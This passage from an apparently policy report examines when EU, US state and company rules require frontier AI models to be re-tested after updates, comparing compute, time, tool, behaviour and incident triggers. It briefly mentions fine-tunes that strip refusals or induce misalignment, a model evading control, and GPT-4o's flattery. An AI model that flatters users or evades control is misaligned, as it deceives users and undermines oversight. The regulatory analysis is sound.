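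Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. According to the text on EUR-Lex, this exemption covers the type of system, not just the copies already sold. A vendor that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it to new customers without a conformity assessment, as long as the design stays the same. If the vendor redesigns the tool to make it fairer, the full rules apply. This gives vendors a reason to leave old systems unchanged, even flawed ones. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

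### The Code of Practice for the most capable models

The rules for general-purpose models already apply. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and the Commission can designate other models as posing such risk. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act leaves most of the detail on repeat testing to the voluntary Code of Practice.

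By August 2025, the Code's signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its duties.

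Measure 1.2 of the chapter requires companies to run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. Each company chooses the trigger points for these evaluations and justifies them in its safety framework. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training, a stage of development, wider access for users, more computing power when the model runs, or new *affordances* (things the model's surroundings enable it to do, such as browse the web). The lighter evaluations needn't meet the Code's standards for rigour. Depending on the results, the company may have to test more thoroughly or carry out a full assessment.

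A full assessment identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again. Its testers must elicit at least as much capability from the model as the people likely to misuse it could, and must test it with the kinds of scaffolds and tools it will have in practice. The Code suggests giving testers at least 20 business days for most risks, and normally requires independent outside evaluators. The company can reuse earlier results that are still appropriate.

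The company must carry out a full assessment before release and describe it in a *Model Report* to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Under Measure 7.6, it must reassess the model and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for release has been materially undermined. The Code gives five examples:

- One of the conditions that the company itself had said would invalidate its case has come about.
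- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for example through further post-training, additional tools or more computation in use.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- Outside developments, such as much better testing methods, suggest that the assessment was materially wrong.

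The Code therefore covers some capability gains that the provider did nothing to cause. If someone publishes a scaffold that makes a model much better at hacking, the model's provider may have to reassess it even though the weights and the product have not changed.

The deadline depends on what prompted the update. After an outside event, the company has a "reasonable amount of time". If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the full assessment and the updated report before making the change available on the market, but only if the change would materially undermine the case for release. The company makes that judgement first.

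It is also sometimes unclear when a change becomes available on the market. Before launch, providers often try out new versions on a fraction of their users or put them on public comparison sites. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It provides a regulated route for real-world trials of high-risk systems, but Schnurr finds no such route for general-purpose models, so it is uncertain whether the assessment has to come before the trial or only before the full launch.

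### The six-month update and its exceptions

For the most capable models that a company has on the market, Measure 7.6 also requires an updated Model Report at least every six months, based on a full assessment. The Future of Life Institute's text lists three exceptions:

1. The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
2. The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
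3. The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk.

Any change rules out the first exception, even one that is not *material* and so does not trigger the rule on deliberate changes. A company that made ten minor updates in six months, none of which needed an assessment by itself, would therefore have to assess their combined effect. This is close to the periodic check that Schnurr proposes for high-risk systems. But the six-month rule stops applying once a model is no longer among the company's most capable, even if millions of people still use it.

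Appendix 2 of the Code sets out what "similarly safe or safer" means. The company first needs a *safe reference model*, which it must know well, usually because it developed the model itself. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have passed a full assessment. There must also be no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must then meet three conditions:

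- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible error and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

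A model that qualifies is also exempt from independent outside evaluation. This saves a good deal of work on a small or cheap version of a model already assessed, which seems a sensible use of the rule. The rule's weak point is its reliance on lightweight benchmarks. Some models make better use of large token budgets than others, as the UK AI Security Institute found in its cyber tests, so two models could score about the same on a lightweight benchmark and differ widely in a longer test. The Code does require a safety margin for measurement error. If the reference model turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

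Minor increases could also accumulate. Suppose model B scores slightly higher than model A, and model C slightly higher than B. If the company has done a separate full assessment of B, it can use B as the reference for C and never has to compare C with A.

### What the Commission can enforce

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the AI Office spent the first year working with signatories and did not treat incomplete implementation as a breach. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce all the duties. Under the Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until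 2 August 2027 to comply.

These powers enforce the Act, and the Code is one way of showing compliance with it. A company that hasn't signed the Code must still evaluate its models and keep its documentation up to date. It can propose other ways of showing compliance, but must persuade the Commission that they are adequate. The six-month rule doesn't itself bind the company. According to the preamble to the 2026 amendment, a code of practice creates no legal presumption that its signatories comply.

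The amendment also put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider developed the underlying model. One authority can therefore look at both the model and the product around it. That should help with changes like those to Claude Code in spring 2026, which were all in the product.

### Later training by the provider and by others

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, all later training by the original provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, whether before or after release. A provider therefore can't avoid its duties by arguing that it assessed the model before the latest update. It also doesn't have to treat every update as a new model with a new release test, so how often it reassesses the model depends mainly on Measures 1.2 and 7.6.

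Someone who modifies another provider's model can become the provider of a new one. According to Schnurr, the guidelines make this depend on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under their practical test, a downstream modifier normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Even then, the European Commission limits the documentation duties to the modification itself. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

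A third is a very large amount. Take a model with 100 billion weights whose original training used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so that the threshold is 10²⁵. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. If a customer fine-tunes the model on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, this uses about

6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁶ = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations,

or less than a five-millionth of the threshold. Betley and colleagues used the same number of examples to make GPT-4o misaligned.

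### Four changes under both sets of rules

The table applies the rules to a general-purpose model whose provider has signed the Code, and to high-risk hiring software after December 2027. For the hiring software, it assumes that the change was not foreseen in the conformity assessment.

| Change | General-purpose model | Hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| New browsing tool | Full assessment before launch, if it materially undermines the case for release | Probably a substantial modification |
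| Larger computing budget | The same | Substantial only if it affects accuracy, bias or another requirement |
| Small fine-tune by a customer | The customer does not become the provider of a new model | The customer becomes the provider if it affects compliance |
| New system prompt | Full assessment only if it materially undermines the case for release | Substantial if it affects compliance or changes the purpose |

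The Code lists additional tools as a possible ground for reassessment, but adding a browsing tool does not always require one. Testers are supposed to give the model the tools that its provider plans to add, so if they tested it with browsing before release, the original assessment may still hold. If another company connects the model to a browser through its own software, the provider has to act only once it becomes aware that such uses have materially changed the risk. A browser is a bigger change for hiring software, because the software could start judging applicants by what it finds about them online.

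Whether a larger computing budget calls for a new assessment depends largely on the budget at which the provider tested. Extra tokens improved results considerably in the UK institute's cyber tests, so a provider that had tested only at a low token limit would have good reason to reassess the model before offering a higher one. If the higher limit was available from the start and customers begin to use it, the provider has made no change, and the rule on assessing changes before launch doesn't apply, but the provider should have tested at that limit before release.

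The two sets of rules differ most when a customer fine-tunes a model. Under the model rules, the customer's training falls far below the computing threshold, even if it removes every refusal. The Code addresses this risk mainly in advance, by requiring the original provider to check whether its safeguards withstand fine-tuning attacks. The system rules have no computing threshold. If a retailer fine-tunes its hiring software on a few thousand past decisions and the software becomes less accurate for older applicants, the retailer has probably become the provider and must carry out a new conformity assessment.

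System prompts are not among the Code's examples, although a signatory must include the prompt in its Model Report. Most edits to a prompt have little to do with systemic risk. The limit on answer length that made Claude Code slightly worse at programming would hardly have undermined Anthropic's case for releasing the model. A prompt that told a model to help with any hacking request might well undermine the case for releasing it. In hiring software, one added sentence could matter a great deal, for example if it told the model to mark down applicants with employment gaps.

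Outsiders will find it hard to see how often companies use these triggers. Companies send updated Model Reports to the AI Office, and signatories must publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Most of the public evidence is in the companies' own system cards. For its always-on agents, dots, OpenAI relied on Astra's original results for dangerous capabilities. The Code allows a company to reuse results that are still appropriate, but OpenAI would have to justify doing so for an agent with a new time budget, particularly in biology.

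## When do American laws and company policies call for a new test?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable AI models. All three require a developer that releases a substantially modified version of a model to publish a report on it. The developer decides which modifications are substantial and which tests to run, so when a model is tested again depends mostly on the developer's own safety policy.

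### What California requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, applies to *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them.

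A *large* frontier developer, with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or evading control. A system card that contains this information counts as a transparency report.

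SB 53 prescribes no particular test. It requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework describing how it assesses dangerous capabilities, and to summarise in its transparency report whatever assessments it carried out under that framework. A developer that commits in its framework to new biology tests for every modified version must run them, but one that makes no commitment about modified versions could probably comply by publishing a report without any new results. Under the European Code, by contrast, a provider must carry out a full assessment before making available a change that materially undermines the case for release.

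A duty to publish still constrains developers somewhat, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that reuses old results for a changed model therefore has to be careful about how it presents them.

### Which modifications are substantial?

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". A large developer must describe in its framework how it decides whether a model meets that description, and it can change its method later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A frontier developer with lower revenue must also report on substantially modified models, but it doesn't need a framework, so it doesn't have to write down a criterion. California's Department of Technology must review several of the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027,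 but "substantially modified" isn't one of the terms it must review.

It is also unclear whether a change outside the weights counts as modifying a model. SB 53 identifies a frontier model by the computation used to train it, which suggests that only further training produces a modified version. But it also defines an AI model as a kind of "system", which could include tools and a scaffold. When OpenAI built its always-on agents, dots, on GPT-6 Astra, it changed the software around the model and how long the model could work. OpenAI would need a new report for this only if changes outside the weights count and the change was substantial.

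The only numerical rule is a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, which includes fine-tuning and other modifications as well as the first training run, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, releases it, and later adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the updated version is a frontier model and needs a report. This can happen only once for each model, because the law sets no higher threshold.

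Customers who fine-tune someone else's model are almost never covered. A person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The fine-tuning example in the previous section used about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, so a customer could remove every refusal from a model without having to file a report under SB 53.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its European one. It does not explain how OpenAI decides that a model is substantially modified. In the closest passage, OpenAI promises to update a model's report in certain cases, such as after further post-training has materially changed the model's capabilities, but only for models subject to the EU AI Act.

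Under SB 53, companies are supposed to design and disclose their safety practices, and government bodies are supposed to verify what the companies claim, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026). An official can't check whether a company applied its criterion to an update if the company never stated one. The report notes that California still has to decide how detailed companies' frameworks should be.

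### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally did not require a report on modified models. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that lawmakers added the requirement through an amendment that mirrors SB 53. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley. Illinois's SB 315 followed in July and uses the same wording.

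| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Report required for | New or substantially modified frontier models | The same | The same |
| Who defines "substantially modified" | The large developer, in its framework | The same, but "in detail" | The large developer, in its framework |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

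The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes the words "in detail", which would make a framework without any criterion for substantial modification harder to defend in New York than in California. New York can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for failing to follow its own framework.

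Illinois is the only one of the three to require audits. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and forbids the developer from making payment depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

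An auditor could go through a year's updates and check whether the developer applied its own criterion to each one. Outsiders can't do this because they often don't know what changed. But the audit covers the developer's compliance and doesn't require the auditor to test the models. A developer whose framework treated only a new generation of models as a substantial modification could make dozens of smaller updates without a report and still pass the audit. The auditor also might not look at an update until months after its release.

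The three laws will probably affect releases nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard because developers will offer the same models in these states as elsewhere.

### Federal access before release

Separately, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the federal government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but officials have put strong pressure on developers, as Lawfare describes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

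The public does not know whether an updated model, or a new agent built on an old one, starts another period of access. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Anthropic's case shows that the government can force a model off the market after release, but it does not establish when someone must test a model again.

### What triggers a new evaluation under company policies?

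The first company policies called for a new test each time *effective compute*, the amount of training computation adjusted for improvements in training methods, grew by a set factor. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set the factor at two, and Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set it at four. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. A 64-fold increase would have meant six tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests for every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

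Newer policies rely more on the company's judgement. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covers every new frontier model. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as offering fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features, if the earlier report no longer reasonably applies. It covers smaller updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, which OpenAI may not know until it has tested them.

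OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework adds a check every six months, but this is weaker than the rule in the European Code that it is meant to reflect. The Code exempts a model from the update only if its capabilities, propensities and affordances have all stayed the same since its last report. OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" the report, and will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not *materially* changed. Under OpenAI's wording, a model that had gained a browsing tool or become more deceptive could miss its six-monthly update. OpenAI's practice may be stricter, because the Code still binds it as a signatory and the public document is only a summary.

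OpenAI also says it may run lighter evaluations "from time to time", for instance when it releases an updated model. It treats a test result as a lower bound on a model's capabilities and applies a safety margin to allow for later gains from scaffolds and elicitation, sometimes by rounding the model up to the next risk level.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, requires a risk assessment for the first external release of a frontier model. Later versions of the model need another if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Google DeepMind tries to test models with the scaffolds people are likely to build around them. It also sets an alert threshold below the danger level, so that a model that could reach that level before the next round of tests should already have triggered a warning. This allows for later gains, but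 only if the gap between the two levels is large enough.

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework has a trigger similar to Google DeepMind's. Amazon promises to re-evaluate a deployed model before any major update that could meaningfully improve its underlying capabilities. The South Korean company Naver kept a numerical rule that calls for a test every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold.

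METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets out detailed triggers for new tests. It is a template for a hypothetical developer, and METR does not present it as ideal. During development, the developer would run light evaluations each time effective compute doubled, after each phase of post-training, and before giving the model new tools or giving more teams access. It would do a full assessment before release and again whenever the model's capabilities, propensities, configurations or affordances changed materially. For its most capable models, it would also repeat the full assessment every six months, with the same exceptions as the Code.

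### How Anthropic's triggers changed

Anthropic introduced its three-month interval to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval to six months in version 2.0 of its policy, saying the shorter one could lead to rushed and lower-quality elicitation. It also disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. It considered the risk from these lapses minimal.

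These rules were still in place in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025. A model needed a comprehensive assessment if its effective compute was at least four times that of the last model to receive one, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic measured those improvements in months because it had no better way to estimate their effect. Its testers were also supposed to forecast informally how much the results might rise with more training and elicitation before the next round of testing.

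Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and made regular Risk Reports central to the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to publishing one every three to six months. Each covers all of its publicly deployed models and internal models that could pose significant additional risk. The reports go further than system cards by assessing the overall level of risk. In its February announcement, Anthropic said it wrote the new version to strengthen what had worked, improve what had not, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

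Under the new schedule, an older model stays in the reports for as long as the public can use it, whereas the European six-month rule covers only a company's most capable models. Another advantage is that the schedule doesn't depend on Anthropic noticing that a model has changed. But a new report doesn't necessarily involve a new test, since Anthropic could base its assessment of an old model partly on old results.

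Critics objected more to Anthropic rewriting its commitments than to the schedule. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the change broke promises many people had relied on in important decisions, and described flexibility as the new version's basic design principle. One commenter on Holden Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees telling them that the policy was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

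Anthropic's experience with the three-month rule gives it a fair argument for flexibility, because a company working to a fixed deadline may finish on time but test poorly. However, flexibility makes it harder for outsiders to tell when the company has missed a test. Under the three-month rule, they could check the dates, as Anthropic did when it reported being three days late.

Anthropic updated the policy to version 3.1 in April and described the edits as minor clarifications. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the Risk Reports and provides for external reviewers.

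These revisions have little direct effect on Anthropic's duties under SB 53, because Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for that law and calls the Responsible Scaling Policy its voluntary safety policy. California can therefore penalise Anthropic for breaking the framework, but probably not for missing a Risk Report that only the voluntary policy requires. Anthropic has also proposed a federal law that would require developers to update a system card when they substantially modify the model.

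### How independent reviewers rated the policies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve developers as they stood in December 2025. Nine, all but those of xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA, addressed when or how often to evaluate models. Only seven addressed how to bring out a model's full capability during a test. Magic's and Naver's policies covered the first but not the second, so these companies could test on schedule and still repeatedly underestimate their models.

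METR recorded whether a policy covered a subject, which is weak evidence of how firm the commitment was. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

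Scores were also low in risk analysis and evaluation, the area closest to re-testing. The median was 17%. A combination of the best practices would have reached only 39%, the lowest such figure of the four areas, compared with 75% for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance methods from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risks don't exist yet.

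The benchmark is demanding, and the scores involve judgement. They also measure written policies, so a company with a vague policy and careful testers would score badly. The scoring predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. But Stelling and colleagues' complaint about vague language applies directly to triggers for new tests. They found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept a commitment. Similarly, OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, a promise it could keep without running any.

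Stelling and colleagues also found that some revisions weakened commitments without clear justification. SB 53 now requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, which should make such weakening easier to see in the documents the law covers.

### What companies have done in practice

Companies have sometimes tested an update as if it were a new model. In October 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name as the June version. It published an addendum to the original model card, and the American and British AI safety institutes tested the upgrade before release.

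In other cases, a company released a model without a safety report because it had put the model in a category that didn't need one. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it told TechCrunch that it would not publish a separate system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. It explained that this first release was experimental, and published the card about three weeks later. Both companies may have tested these models thoroughly, but customers had no report to consult at launch.

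SB 53 now limits this choice for models above its computing threshold. The law defines "deploying" a model as making it available to others, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, so an experimental label alone would probably not excuse a missing report if ordinary customers could use the model. A company could still decide that an updated version was not substantially modified.

Even when a company publishes a report, people may disagree about whether it followed its framework. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which it was treating as "High" in cyber capability, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods (Fortune, 2026). It said the model had completed its full testing process and had shown no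 such ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode disputed OpenAI's interpretation and said the company had not followed its plan.

The dispute was about safeguards, but the same difficulty would arise over a missed re-test. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. To prove a violation, California would have to show what the framework required for that particular update, and a company that had written "as appropriate" could easily defend itself.

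## Can a re-testing trigger catch the changes that matter?

The rules and company policies described so far use five main kinds of re-testing trigger: the amount of training computation, the time since the last test, new tools or permissions, a measured change in behaviour, and incidents. An ideal trigger would require a new test after every change that makes a model more dangerous and after few other changes. Outsiders would also be able to tell when it applied. Each of the five falls short of this ideal for a different reason.

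| Trigger | What it misses | What it flags needlessly | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Small fine-tunes, new tools, longer runs | Long training on harmless material | Whoever trains the model; others can only estimate |
| Elapsed time | Changes that come and go between tests | Models that have not changed | Anyone who knows the date of the last test |
| New tools or permissions | Better use of existing tools | Most routine additions | Whoever adds them, often a customer |
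| Change in behaviour | Behaviour that nobody measured | Chance differences and changes of style | Anyone who can test both versions |
| Incidents | Abilities that nobody has yet misused, or that nobody has noticed | Accidents with other causes | Users, victims and the provider, each in part |

### What a compute trigger misses

For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the Commission's one-third threshold is 10²⁵ operations. A fine-tune that uses 1% of the original training computation takes 3 × 10²³ operations, or 3% of the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that most fine-tunes use even less, sometimes under 0.01% of the original training computation.

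Small amounts of further training can still matter. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a method called UL2R that greatly improved a language model's performance with 0.1% to 1% of the computation used to train it originally. Training on as few as ten examples can remove a model's refusals.

In an article written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models from 2024. GPT-4o scored 48% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 50% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The reasoning model o1, at its high effort setting, scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks o1's extra training probably used less than 10% as much computation as GPT-4o's initial training run, and that using the same computation for more initial training would hardly have changed the scores.

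These are best guesses, because OpenAI has not said how much computation o1 took or confirmed that it was built on GPT-4o. The model also used more computation on each answer, so training doesn't explain the whole gain. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* cites a much higher estimate, that post-training may have made up 40% of o1's total training computation. If the initial training run made up the rest, post-training used two-thirds as much computation as that run. The two estimates may count different things, but the first puts o1 well below a one-third threshold and the second puts it at twice that threshold.

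The one-third rule wouldn't have applied to o1, because OpenAI made the change to its own model. (The Commission's consultation draft would have applied the one-third threshold to a provider's own new versions too, as Hacker and Holweg explain.) So although the comparison doesn't show a gap in that rule, it is evidence that the amount of computation is a poor guide to how much a model's capabilities have improved.

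Another of Epoch AI's examples comes closer to the one-third threshold. DeepSeek R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% after 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much computation as the base model's first training run. A customer who did the same to another company's model would still be below the re-testing threshold.

Computation is also hard to count. In *distillation*, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training computation, and most rules would count only the computation used to train the student. Developers also train separate models to score answers during reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI notes that current rules leave this computation out.

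A lower threshold would catch more. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that fine-tuning should count towards legal thresholds once it exceeds 15% of the original training computation. They looked for the smallest increase that reliably improves a model. A model's loss in predicting text varies by about 1% by chance, so they required a 2% improvement. In published scaling data, loss falls roughly as computation to the power 0.15, which gives

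0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4% more computation, which they round up. For the example model, the new threshold would be 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, still 15 times more than the 1% fine-tune. Loss on general text also says little about whether a model still refuses dangerous requests.

A compute threshold low enough to trigger re-testing when a model loses its refusals would also trigger it for almost every harmless fine-tune. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models.

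### The case for keeping compute

A developer knows roughly how much computation training will use before it starts, an advantage that no behavioural measure shares. An auditor can check the figure afterwards and compare it between companies. Epoch AI therefore still considers compute thresholds useful for picking out models that deserve scrutiny, even if the thresholds predict capabilities badly.

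Compute thresholds also exempt most small developers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs about $100 million, so fine-tuning it with 15% as much compute would cost around $15 million. Universities, individuals and small firms would rarely spend that much.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, answers the objection that users can make up for less training by letting a model run for longer. On the benchmarks in the analysis, models with more training scored higher at every token budget, and the gains from extra tokens eventually levelled off. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training computation takes about 25 times as much computation at use. The ratio is smaller in the worked example, where the model with less training needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the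 GPQA Diamond score that the other reached with 111,300, a factor of 14. Substituting longer runs for training may be easier in cybersecurity, where the UK AI Security Institute's tests found no levelling off at 50 million tokens.

This is a good defence of using compute to choose which models to regulate, but a weaker defence of using it to trigger re-testing. Once a model is on the market, its training compute stays the same while its users buy more tokens and build better scaffolds. Ruiloba Portilla also found that newer models can generally use more tokens before their scores stop rising.

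### Dates, components and incidents

Re-testing on a fixed date does not depend on anyone noticing a change. If the testers use current methods, it can catch gains from cheaper computation or from a scaffold that someone outside the company published. Outsiders can also see whether the company kept to the date.

A re-testing trigger will usually miss short-lived faults. The three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. One test on a random day in each six-month period would have had a 19% chance of falling within the longest of them and a 2% chance of falling within the shortest. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes the same weakness in updating risk models by the calendar alone, which leads to too few updates when things change fast and wasted work when they don't. The participants couldn't agree on how often to update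 the models, but most wanted substantive changes to prompt updates.

A trigger based on components fires as soon as one of them changes. Abraham and Bucknall propose one alongside triggers for capability and for drift in behaviour. They argue that current rules focus mainly on the weights, while many changes happen in the software and settings around them. A rule that also covered those would have flagged all the Claude Code changes. It would also flag each reworded prompt, so the provider would need a quick way to dismiss trivial edits. Providers have complete records of their own edits, but they often can't see which tools a customer has connected.

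Incidents can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, as users' complaints did with GPT-4o's flattery. But by then the harm has begun, and someone who has used a model to build malware is unlikely to report it. The workshop report's broader list of possible triggers includes a newly documented attack campaign, the release of a much more capable model, and evidence against one of a risk model's core assumptions. A provider could act on these before its own product causes harm.

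### Measuring the change in behaviour

The most direct approach is to compare how the old and new versions behave. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) develop this approach in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They offer two measures for deciding when a modified model has changed enough to count as a new one.

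One trigger is based on the distance between capability profiles. Testers score each version on several broad abilities and add up the absolute differences. If an update changes four scores by +3, 0, −1 and 0, the distance is 4. If the next update changes them by +2, 0, −1 and 0, that adds 3, and the final version is 7 from the original. Distances add up this way as long as each ability keeps moving in the same direction, which makes the measure useful for tracking a series of updates. The largest single difference would not always add up this way.

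The other measure compares individual answers. Two versions can have the same accuracy while getting different questions right. The measure, called CAPA, adjusts for the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a tenth of a model's answers to four-option questions change between versions, but its accuracy stays at 80%. The two versions then agree on 90% of the questions. If their answers were unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 65%. This gives a κ of 0.71, where 1 would mean identical answers.

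Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth and a profile depends less on the choice of benchmark. This preference seems wrong for safety testing. As they acknowledge, a profile would not flag a model that had improved at only a few specific tasks, and one of those tasks might be planning a cyberattack. Comparing individual answers to questions about dangerous subjects would be more likely to detect such an improvement.

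They leave changes in propensity to future work, and they don't count prompts, tools or scaffolds as changes to the model. They set no threshold, which they regard as a policy decision. Checking whether behaviour has changed can be "moderately burdensome", so they suggest experiments to find less burdensome proxies. Researchers would apply one method, such as fine-tuning with adapters, at different strengths to several models, and check whether the amount of computation or data used predicts the change in behaviour. The prediction might be imprecise, since Choi and colleagues got very different models by repeating a single recipe.

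### Combining computation with a review of consequences

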